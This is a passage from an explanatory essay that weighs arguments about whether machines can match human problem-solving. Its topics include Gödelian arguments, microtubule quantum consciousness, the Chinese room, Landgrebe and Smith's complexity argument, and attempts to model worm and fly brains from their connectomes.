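The weak point is the claim that they could see that $A$ is sound. Chalmers objects that Penrose imagines $A$ as a tidy list of axioms and rules, but it might be a simulation of a whole brain that takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no. A logician could restate the simulation as axioms and rules, but the rules might be as complicated as the simulation. Every step of a written proof can be obvious even if the brain process that produced the proof is far too complicated to check.

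In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a more careful conclusion, that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. Chalmers accepts this and finds it harmless to the view that minds are machines, since mathematicians might use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

Penrose (1996) replied that such an algorithm could exist but is very unlikely, because it would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond standard set theory, which was no use to our ancestors. He thinks natural selection favoured a general ability to understand things. But that is no reason to think the ability is uncomputable. Our ancestors had no use for calculus either, and natural selection still gave them brains that could learn it. A computable procedure for learning in general would have been just as useful to them as an uncomputable ability.

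The same book contains a newer argument that avoids this problem. Let "I am F" mean that F captures every method of mathematical proof available to me.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. The system F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is then sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am F, and this is exactly the kind of thing that F′ ought to be able to do.
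6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

This argument doesn't require anyone to examine F to find out whether it is sound. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws in earlier ones. He came to believe that the problem was the mathematician's certainty that her own reasoning is sound, and he supported this with a proof suggested by Daryl McCullough.

Suppose she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, and that she can reason about them. She uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence H that amounts to "I do not believe H". If she believed H, she would believe that she doesn't believe it. She would also believe that she does, because she knows what she believes. But she is certain that her beliefs are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe H. This conclusion is H, so now she believes it and has contradicted herself. The proof doesn't assume that she is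 a computer, so the contradiction that Penrose found is no reason to reject the supposition that she is one.

Penrose answered that his argument concerns only beliefs that particular computations never stop. He described an imaginary reasoner that believes all true statements of this kind and no others. It can trust itself without contradiction, because "I do not believe H" is not such a statement. But no computer could be that reasoner, and the dispute is about whether people are anything like it. A mechanist can say that mathematicians are very confident of their own soundness but not certain of it. If so, they can't use "I am F" to prove the new Gödel sentence.

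Real mathematicians also make mistakes. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem. No one found the error in it until 1890. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected and that he is concerned with what people can see to be true in principle. He also asked how a mere computer could strive towards an ideal that no computation reaches.

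One answer is that a program that keeps proving theorems in a sound system also gets closer to the complete truth about numbers without ever reaching it. We can also learn little about an actual mathematician's brain from an argument about an ideal mathematician who lives forever and corrects every mistake.

Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem did nothing to strengthen that view. He also found several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel. Penrose largely accepted that these were errors, though both men agreed that the main argument did not depend on them.

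### Gödel's either-or

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number solutions of equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them.

According to Lucas, Gödel thought that there were no such problems and that the mind therefore surpasses every machine. But Gödel did not claim to have proved this. Penrose reports that Gödel could not rule out a theorem-proving machine that matched human mathematical understanding. People might even come across one by experiment, but they could not prove that it was sound.

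The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, thought that even the either-or claim should be treated with care, because it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine. Saying that a Turing machine could represent the mind does not explain how it would do so.

If some problems are absolutely unsolvable for people, that gives people no advantage over machines. People have an advantage only if the mind surpasses every machine, and Gödel could not prove that it does.

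### Quantum events in microtubules

Penrose needed a physical process in the brain that no computer could reproduce, so he proposed new physics. Standard quantum mechanics would not be enough, because a quantum computer may be much faster than an ordinary one at some tasks, but it can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once, until a measurement gives one definite result. On the standard account the result is random. Penrose proposed that gravity ends superpositions without any measurement, after a time of roughly

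$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $E_G$ is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of matter. He suggested that the result is then neither random nor computable. In the mid-1990s he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff located this process in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that act as scaffolding and transport tracks inside cells. The proteins would stay in a shared superposition until gravity ended it, and each such event would be a moment of consciousness.

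Critics doubted the proposal from the start. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Stanley Klein, who thought the brain was too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to influence neurons. When the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the theory, Penrose and Hameroff called their arguments "highly misleading".

Collisions and electrical forces from the surroundings destroy a superposition, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule and as little as 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a firing neuron. The brain processes that matter for thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule figure is at least ten billion times too short.

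In 2002, Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the superposed states were much further apart. Using their own assumptions, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Penrose and Hameroff had discussed events lasting about a fortieth of a second, so even the longest of these times was about 250 times too short. They argued that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could protect the superposition for longer.

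Later experiments have not settled the matter. In 2021 physicists reported a search at the Gran Sasso underground laboratory in Italy for the faint radiation that particles should emit if gravity ends superpositions in the simplest way. The results ruled out that version, but Penrose's own version need not produce radiation. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules, and the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but that part need not be quantum, because neurons also depend on microtubules for transport. Another group reported in 2024 that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively, a quantum effect that can occur at body temperature, but this falls far short of a superposition that lasts a fortieth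 of a second.

None of these experiments tested whether anything in the brain is uncomputable, which is the only part of the proposal that would limit what computers can solve.

### An argument against a simulated universe

In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino applied similar reasoning to the whole universe in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treated a final theory of physics as a formal system from which space and time would follow. By Gödel's theorem, such a system would leave some truths about the universe unproved. They concluded that a complete account of the universe needs non-algorithmic understanding, citing Lucas and Penrose in support. They argued that the universe therefore can't be a computer simulation, because a simulation is algorithmic.

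The objection is that a computer can simulate a world without being able to prove every truth about it. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules. Any laptop can run it, yet no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. There are also truths about its patterns that a given formal system can't prove. Unprovable truths of this sort about our universe would not prevent a computer from simulating it. Faizal and his co-authors would have to show that some physical event depends on an uncomputable fact, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that.

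### Proofs found by machines

The AI-produced proofs of 2026 do not affect the formal argument, and thousands more would not either. A proof checked in Lean is a proof in a formal system, and Gödel's theorem is about what such a system cannot prove.

People who found the Gödelian argument convincing often also believed that mathematical insight itself is beyond algorithms. Feferman held a version of this belief without relying on Gödel. He described the search for a proof as "a marvelous combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration" for which there are no general rules. A machine could check the finished proof, but he thought it could not share the understanding that led to it.

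If that understanding is the ability to find hard proofs, the proofs machines have found count heavily against the claim. The systems that found them run on ordinary computers, so an algorithm was enough for those problems. Feferman was right that no one can write down general rules for success, but a trained network doesn't need anyone to do so.

Penrose could reply that he means a different ability, seeing that a whole system of axioms is trustworthy and then going beyond it. Proofs from axioms that mathematicians already accept don't test this. A better test would be whether a machine could propose a new axiom and give reasons that persuade mathematicians to adopt it.

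Scientists rarely need to go beyond the usual axioms, though. Feferman points out that logicians have formalized most everyday mathematics in relatively weak systems. All the mathematics science uses appears to fit into a system no more doubtful than ordinary arithmetic. A machine confined to such a system could still, in principle, solve nearly every mathematical problem a scientist is likely to give it.

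## From 1980: whether a brain can be simulated, and what a simulation would do

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that people can reach answers that no machine can. Searle's best-known objection, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is that running a program is never enough to produce understanding, even if the computer answers every question correctly. He thought engineers could create a mind artificially only by duplicating the causal powers of the brain.

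### The Chinese room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes and uses the rules to work out which ones to hand out in response to others. The people outside read the symbols they send in as questions and the ones he hands out as answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

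His original target was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. An essay in The New Atlantis separates three claims that Searle went on to make:

- A computer that follows the same formal rules as a person need not understand what the person understands.
- A program can appear to understand without understanding.
- No program could ever produce understanding.

According to the essay, the last claim doesn't follow from the story, because showing that one program lacks understanding doesn't show that all possible programs do.

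Searle's critics most often gave the "systems reply": the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rules and room does. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work entirely in his head, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy replied in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that the man would then be running an interpreter, a program that carries out another program, which is common in computing. An interpreter can't do everything that the programs it runs can do, so the man might not understand Chinese even if the memorized program did. McCarthy's reply doesn't show that the program does understand it.

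Other critics asked what would happen if the program copied a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle changed the story so that the man opens and closes valves in a set of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn found this hard to believe. He imagined a surgeon replacing your brain cells one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would go on talking exactly as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

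Some critics replied that giving the computer cameras and arms would connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle answered that a camera would only send the man more symbols. Ma and Narayanan (2026) defend a newer version of this reply in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that a program that only manipulates symbols can't generalize beyond its training, whereas one that acts and observes the results can learn what causes what. They think a digital environment such as the internet would be enough. Unlike the other replies, theirs is partly about what a machine can do, but it is advice on how to build one and sets no limit on what machines could achieve.

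If only problem-solving is at issue, we don't need to decide who won, because Searle's story assumes that the answers are good. He made this explicit in a 1999 review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, where he accepted for the sake of argument everything Kurzweil had forecast about what computers would be able to do. He also described a "chess room", in which a man who doesn't know chess wins games by looking up meaningless symbols. He thought that a chess computer has no intelligence in the psychological sense, but that people may still call it more intelligent than the world champion in another sense, "because it can produce better results". Problem-solving intelligence is intelligence in that second sense.

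### Which properties survive simulation

Searle also said that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. In 1999 he added that nobody would expect a perfect simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza.

Suppose a computer simulates a person multiplying 17 by 23 on paper. The simulated person writes down 51, then 340, and adds them to get 391. That is the actual product, and anyone who needs it can use it, even though the ink and paper were only simulated.

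A storm wets things by dropping water on them, and a simulated storm contains no water. But the result of a multiplication is information, which is the same whether it is held in ink, in voltages or in someone's memory. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that emulations of information processing, including thinking, can be the real thing. The argument about problem-solving requires only that a simulation's answers be real answers, and a chess move or a proof is information just as 391 is.

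Some scientific work can't be done by simulation alone. A simulated chemist can work out which flask to heat and for how long, but a person or a robot has to heat it.

Searle could reply that even the multiplication depends on an observer. In his view, a calculator is a circuit with changing voltages, and it does arithmetic only because people interpret the voltages as numbers. He may well be right, but that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. A mathematician also has to interpret the symbols in a printed proof, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on that either.

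Defenders of the objection can't use Searle's argument to show that really hard problems require conscious understanding, because his story works only if the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

### Deutsch's principle

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is a strong physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine can't perfectly simulate quantum systems, and he described a universal quantum computer that could.

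The argument from this principle to the brain is short:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. Therefore a universal computer can simulate a brain.

In quantum mechanics, the operator that turns an isolated system's present state into its state after a time $t$ is

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar},$$

where $H$, the Hamiltonian, represents the system's energy and so determines how it changes. The simulation would start with the brain's present state and apply this operator. If it were accurate enough, and also simulated what the brain sees and hears, it would reach the answers the brain would have reached.

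Deutsch's principle is an unproven conjecture about physics, and physicists don't yet have a complete theory to check it against. Penrose's proposal about gravity would be an exception if it were true. Relying on the principle therefore means betting that the brain contains no uncomputable process. This seems a good bet, since no experiment has found one anywhere.

The principle supports the second of the five steps, that a procedure can reproduce the brain's working, but not the third, which concerns how much computation this takes. An exact description of just 300 particles with two possible states each takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer could never simulate a brain that way. Researchers who simulate worm and fly brains model whole cells instead, which takes far less computation but assumes that the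 finer details can be left out.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim that no one will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a machine that copes with the world at least as well as people do. In outline, they argue:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
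2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So an AGI is impossible.

They mean mathematically impossible, in the same way that it is impossible to write a program that decides whether any given program will stop. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

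A complex system, in their sense, has parts that depend on each other, with several forces acting on them at once. Energy keeps flowing through the system, so it never settles into equilibrium. Its behaviour depends on its surroundings and its history, and even the list of quantities needed to describe it can change. An engine that follows explicit equations may be very complicated without being complex in this way.

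Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the restated argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if the average over one long run is the same as the average over many runs at a single moment. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

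The table shows what happens to players who start with £100.

| Rounds | Average over all players | Middle player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | £13,150 | £0.52 |

After 100 rounds about 86% of players have lost money, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average. A player who knew only the average would badly misjudge her own chances.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a network's average error on a set of examples,

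$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's answer to example $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ measures how far apart they are. A low average error is a reliable guide to later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its surroundings keep producing cases from new distributions, so no training set can ever be representative. People, they say, respond well to such situations without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence.

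The table above models a non-ergodic process, and a few lines of code would extend it to any number of rounds, so the gamble doesn't show that such processes are impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. It shows how an average can mislead, but the claim that nobody can model a brain needs other evidence.

The point about training is sound but too weak to support their conclusion. It shows only that nobody can guarantee in advance how a network will do on new kinds of cases. The network may still do well, and nobody can guarantee how a person will do either. Their definition also fits conversation better than science. A mathematician who trains for twenty years and then spends seven years on one proof is not responding without preparation.

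### Their three answers to Deutsch

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they don't claim that its workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. But they give three reasons why Deutsch's principle doesn't refute their position.

They begin by noting that it is a conjecture, and add that modern physics has only very incomplete models of nature, most of which suit artificial or idealized settings. These points are fair, but they leave open a question that Landgrebe and Smith claim to have settled.

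They then point out that a simulation needs a starting state and a Hamiltonian. For a brain, that means about 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. This is a strong reason to think no one will ever copy a particular brain particle by particle. It would be a reason against AGI only if solving problems required that much exactness, and brains suggest it doesn't, since a scientist can still do physics even though the state of her particles keeps changing.

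Finally, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce one run of a non-ergodic system. But the real brain can't predict an open environment either, so a simulated Einstein that forecast the world no better than Einstein did would not be a defective simulation.

So despite the word "mathematical", their objection is mainly to the fourth step, finding the program. They accept that a suitable computation might exist in principle, but deny that anyone could ever find out what it is.

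### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport distinguishes two meanings of "cannot": that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but that their evidence supports only the weaker one. They have no proof like the one for the halting problem, and they often write of "existing" mathematics or "known" models. When they do rule out new mathematics, they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own source, a textbook on complex systems, describes such systems as algorithmic.

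His other main criticism is of the premise that an AGI must emulate the brain. He points out that most AI researchers would be content to get the same results in some other way. It also isn't clear which brain to emulate, because people differ. Human ability covers a range, and a machine's ability only has to fall within that range.

To surpass the best scientists, a machine would have to exceed that range, which is harder. This doesn't require a more exact copy of the brain. A perfect emulation of an average brain would be no closer to outdoing Einstein than an average person is.

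Rapaport also doubts that perfection would be useful. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it. He adds that every model leaves things out, and that a person who tried to attend to everything couldn't act. He cites the physicist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

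Landgrebe and Smith reply in their book that they considered ways of building an AGI without emulating human intelligence and rejected them. Their reason is again that any such machine would need a model of a complex system. This may be true of a machine that engineers design part by part, but natural selection produced brains without using a model.

### Chaos and noise

Landgrebe and Smith also argue against approximate models on the grounds that the results of applying one to a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport, who quotes this passage, takes it to be about how long the computation would take, but it sounds more like a description of chaos.

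In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 30 steps. Measuring twice as precisely delays this by only one step. If brains are chaotic, even an excellent simulation would soon have different thoughts from the original brain.

This limits a simulation's predictions much more than its abilities. A weather simulation can't predict whether it will rain in London on a given day three months from now, but it can still produce realistic weather, with fronts and storms of the right sizes. A simulated mathematician might likewise try a different approach from the real one and still find a proof. A small distraction, such as a noise in the street, might also have changed the real mathematician's approach.

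An essay in The New Atlantis raises a related worry about copying neurons. Nobody designed the neuron, so researchers have no specification to copy and must work out what it does from observation. The essay also discusses how accurate the copy would have to be. A computer whose processor got 95% of its operations right would be useless, and even 99.9% might not be enough for a program with billions of instructions.

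Brains tolerate errors far better than ordinary programs do. The junctions between neurons often fail to pass on a signal, and neurons die throughout life, yet people go on reasoning. A copy should therefore tolerate random errors of about the same size. Consistent errors could be more serious. If every copied connection strengthened slightly too much each time the network learned something, the mistakes might build up over months. Only experiments can show how accurate a copy has to be, and a machine with a different design doesn't have to meet this standard.

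### The universal approximation theorem

Some supporters of neural networks answer Landgrebe and Smith with a theorem that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero. Then there is a network $g$ that stays within the tolerance everywhere in the region:

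$$\sup_{x \in K} \lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert < \varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b).$$

Here $A$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the middle layer, $\sigma$ is the response of each unit, and $C$ contains the output weights. In the version that Landgrebe and Smith cite, $\sigma$ can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

For example, nine on-off units can approximate $x^2$ between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. The first switches on when $x$ passes √0.1 ≈ 0.32, the next at √0.2 ≈ 0.45, and so on up to √0.9 ≈ 0.95. The output is 0.05 plus 0.1 for every unit that is on. At $x = 0.6$, three units are on, so the network gives 0.35, close to the true value of 0.36. With 99 units, the error is at most 0.005. Smooth units with steep slopes can approximate the curve in the same way.

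If solving problems amounts to turning inputs into outputs, then some network can do it as accurately as anyone likes. But the theorem guarantees only that such a network exists. As Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out, it doesn't show that training on a finite set of examples will ever find the right weights. They add that it covers only a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the world keeps changing.

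The theorem also allows networks too large for anyone to build. Dividing one input into ten intervals takes about ten units, but dividing each of 100 inputs into ten intervals gives 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

A huge table of answers to every possible question would also match any function, but nobody would take that as evidence that AI will succeed. The theorem removes one possible objection, that networks can't represent the answers. People still have to find out by trying whether training produces a good network of practical size.

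### Whether the argument proves too much

Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, and Rapaport mentions that their examples include steam engines and computers. If nobody can build useful things without an adequate model of the complex systems involved, much engineering should be impossible. For example, aircraft fly through turbulent air every day, though Landgrebe and Smith say that no model can compute turbulent flows exactly.

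ChatGPT soon tested their claims about language. The book claimed that machines could not reach even a crow's level of intelligence. According to Rapaport, it also stated that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes that the book came out in August 2022, only a few months before ChatGPT. Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did give such responses, though without understanding them.

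By 2026 Landgrebe and Smith were describing language models as partial models that get syntax mostly right, and as very effective for programming if people review the output carefully. They attributed high test scores largely to contamination, meaning the test questions were in the training data. They also predicted that machines would fail on sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. The AI-produced proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this, because nobody had previously written a proof of those statements for a machine to memorize.

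Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has fixed rules. They had already accepted that machines can outperform people in narrow settings that rules completely determine, and had called the program AlphaGo's victory over people at Go a stunning achievement. But if mathematics is an exception too, their argument no longer applies to much of problem-solving, where a right answer usually stays right even when the rest of the world changes.

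The argument is more relevant to the whole research job, in which a scientist has to notice something new and decide what to do about it, because no fixed set of examples covers that. But human scientists also learn from the past and work with partial models of a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith agree that scientists do this with brains that obey physical laws, and they name no physical process in the brain that a machine couldn't have. They can say only that nobody knows how to describe what the brain is doing. But AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions even though nobody could write down how strong players do it.

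## From 1986: measuring and copying brains

The first of the five steps is that problem-solving depends on the brain's structure and activity. If that is true, damage to some parts of the brain should make people worse at solving problems, which doctors can check.

### Damaged brains and large brains

In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar and her colleagues studied 80 patients, each with damage to a limited area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They measured the patients' fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems without relying on learned facts. In brain scans, tests of fluid intelligence activate two regions in the frontal lobes and one in the parietal lobes, further back. Damage to any of these regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, but damage outside them did not.

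Researchers disagree about exactly which parts of the brain matter. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (2010), a study of 241 patients, found that the nerve fibres connecting the frontal and parietal regions matter too. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* criticizes earlier studies for relying mainly on veterans with penetrating head wounds, which also cause scattered damage that a simple map leaves out. Its results, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*, point mainly to the right frontal lobe. But all these studies found that some brain damage makes people worse at reasoning.

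Brain size is a much weaker guide. The first study to use MRI scans, in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence among 40 college students. The correlation fell as samples grew. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled results from about 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. It was 0.30 in published results but 0.17 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers had been more willing to publish large effects.

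To avoid this bias, Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, registered their analysis in advance. They used scans of 13,608 British adults and controlled for sex, age, height, social position and genetic ancestry. The correlation between brain size and intelligence test scores was 0.19. Their main test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and noisy tests make correlations look smaller than they are. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, reports a correlation of 0.276 for 18,426 people from the same database, and 0.39 for the studies that gave healthy adults the best tests.

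Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that goes along with variation in brain volume. The last column of the table assumes that scores and brain volume both follow a bell curve.

| Data | Correlation | Share of variation | Chance that the person with the larger brain scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students, 1991 | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Healthy adults, best tests | 0.39 | 15% | 63% |
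| Pietschnig's 2015 analysis | 0.24 | 5.8% | 58% |
| Nave and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.6% | 56% |

On Nave's figure, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about three IQ points above average. Even on the 0.39 estimate, brain size doesn't account for at least 85% of the variation in scores. Some of that is measurement error, and the rest includes the brain's wiring and chemistry and what a person has learned. Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but their average scores differ very little or not at all. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate of 257 billion neurons for an elephant, about three times the human number. So an engineer can't expect to build a better problem-solver just by adding more parts if nothing else about the design is right.

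The evidence from brain damage supports mechanism but doesn't rule out a soul. Someone who believes in souls could compare the frontal lobes to a radio, which plays music badly when damaged even though the music comes from somewhere else. One test is to build a copy of a nervous system from its known physical parts and see whether the copy behaves like the animal. If it does, those parts are enough to produce at least that behaviour.

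### The worm's wiring

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. To make a connectome, researchers slice the tissue very thinly, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this first map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or roughly $5 million in all. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* notes that the map had a major gap among the neurons of the cord along the worm's belly. Later teams filled the gap, and about ten complete maps now exist.

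Even so, the map is a poor guide to what the neurons do. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 living worms and watched the other neurons for a response. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and in 1,310 pairs the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

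They then simulated the same experiment on a computer, taking the strength of each connection from the wiring map and using gene activity to estimate whether it excites or inhibits. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for predictions no better than giving every pair the average response. The wiring model scored below 0. Pairs with a large predicted response still tended to respond more strongly, but some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response.

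To test whether the map had the right connections but the wrong strengths, Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their measurements as well as possible, without adding connections. The agreement improved but remained poor.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift through the tissue to cells they aren't connected to. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on mutant worms that largely lack this kind of signalling, and the wiring model fitted these worms better, though still not well. The same chemicals can reverse the effect of a connection. One temperature-sensing neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour, but excites it instead because it also releases one of these chemicals.

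No model could have scored 1 on this test, because the same stimulation often produced different responses at different times. The worms were also immobilized and less active than normal ones.

These results are evidence against the idea that a nervous system can be copied from its wiring alone. They are much weaker evidence against the second step, that a procedure can reproduce the brain's working. Drifting chemicals are as physical as wiring, and once someone has measured how they spread and what they do, a computer can calculate both.

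### A model of the fly's brain

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a map of its brain into a working model with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Each model neuron has a voltage $v$ that follows two equations:

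$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}.$$

Here $g$ is the input from other neurons, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts. The constants $T$ (20 milliseconds) and $\tau$ (5 milliseconds) set how quickly the voltage and the input fade. When another neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to $g$ for every synapse between the two, or subtracts that amount if it is inhibitory. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

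One signal through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.043 millivolts, because the input fades while the voltage is still rising. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, which takes simultaneous signals through about 160 excitatory synapses, or repeated signals through fewer. Shiu and colleagues took every number except the 0.275 from earlier work and did not train the model.

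When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the signal spread through the brain and activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube. A real fly also extends the tube when it tastes sugar. To find out whether the wiring was responsible, they shuffled the connection strengths at random. The motor neuron fired in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only one out of 100 with shuffled ones.

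They also tested the model's predictions on living flies. It predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would lift the tube if activated, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would do nothing, four also lifted the tube. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95%. But only 14 types lifted the tube, so predicting "nothing happens" every time would have been right 87% of the time.

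Of the 164 predictions they could test, 91% were correct, and 84% were correct when this set was excluded. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt, but the model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding on weak sugar and do not stop flies from feeding on strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

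The model can't learn, and it leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, the chemicals that drift through the tissue, and hunger and other internal states. Its neurons are silent until something activates them, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. The model therefore can't show what happens when one neuron releases another from constant inhibition.

Shiu's model did far better than the worm model partly because its test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about short paths from the senses to the muscles, and the path for feeding was already well studied. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly every neuron in the head responds to every other.

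### Flies in virtual bodies

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly walking to food, cleaning its antennae and eating. A co-founder called it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, says that Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly.

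Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model with an existing simulation of a fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the simulated body to the brain model and passes the activity of a few output neurons back to the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. The team set by hand how strongly each of the few it used affects turning or speed.

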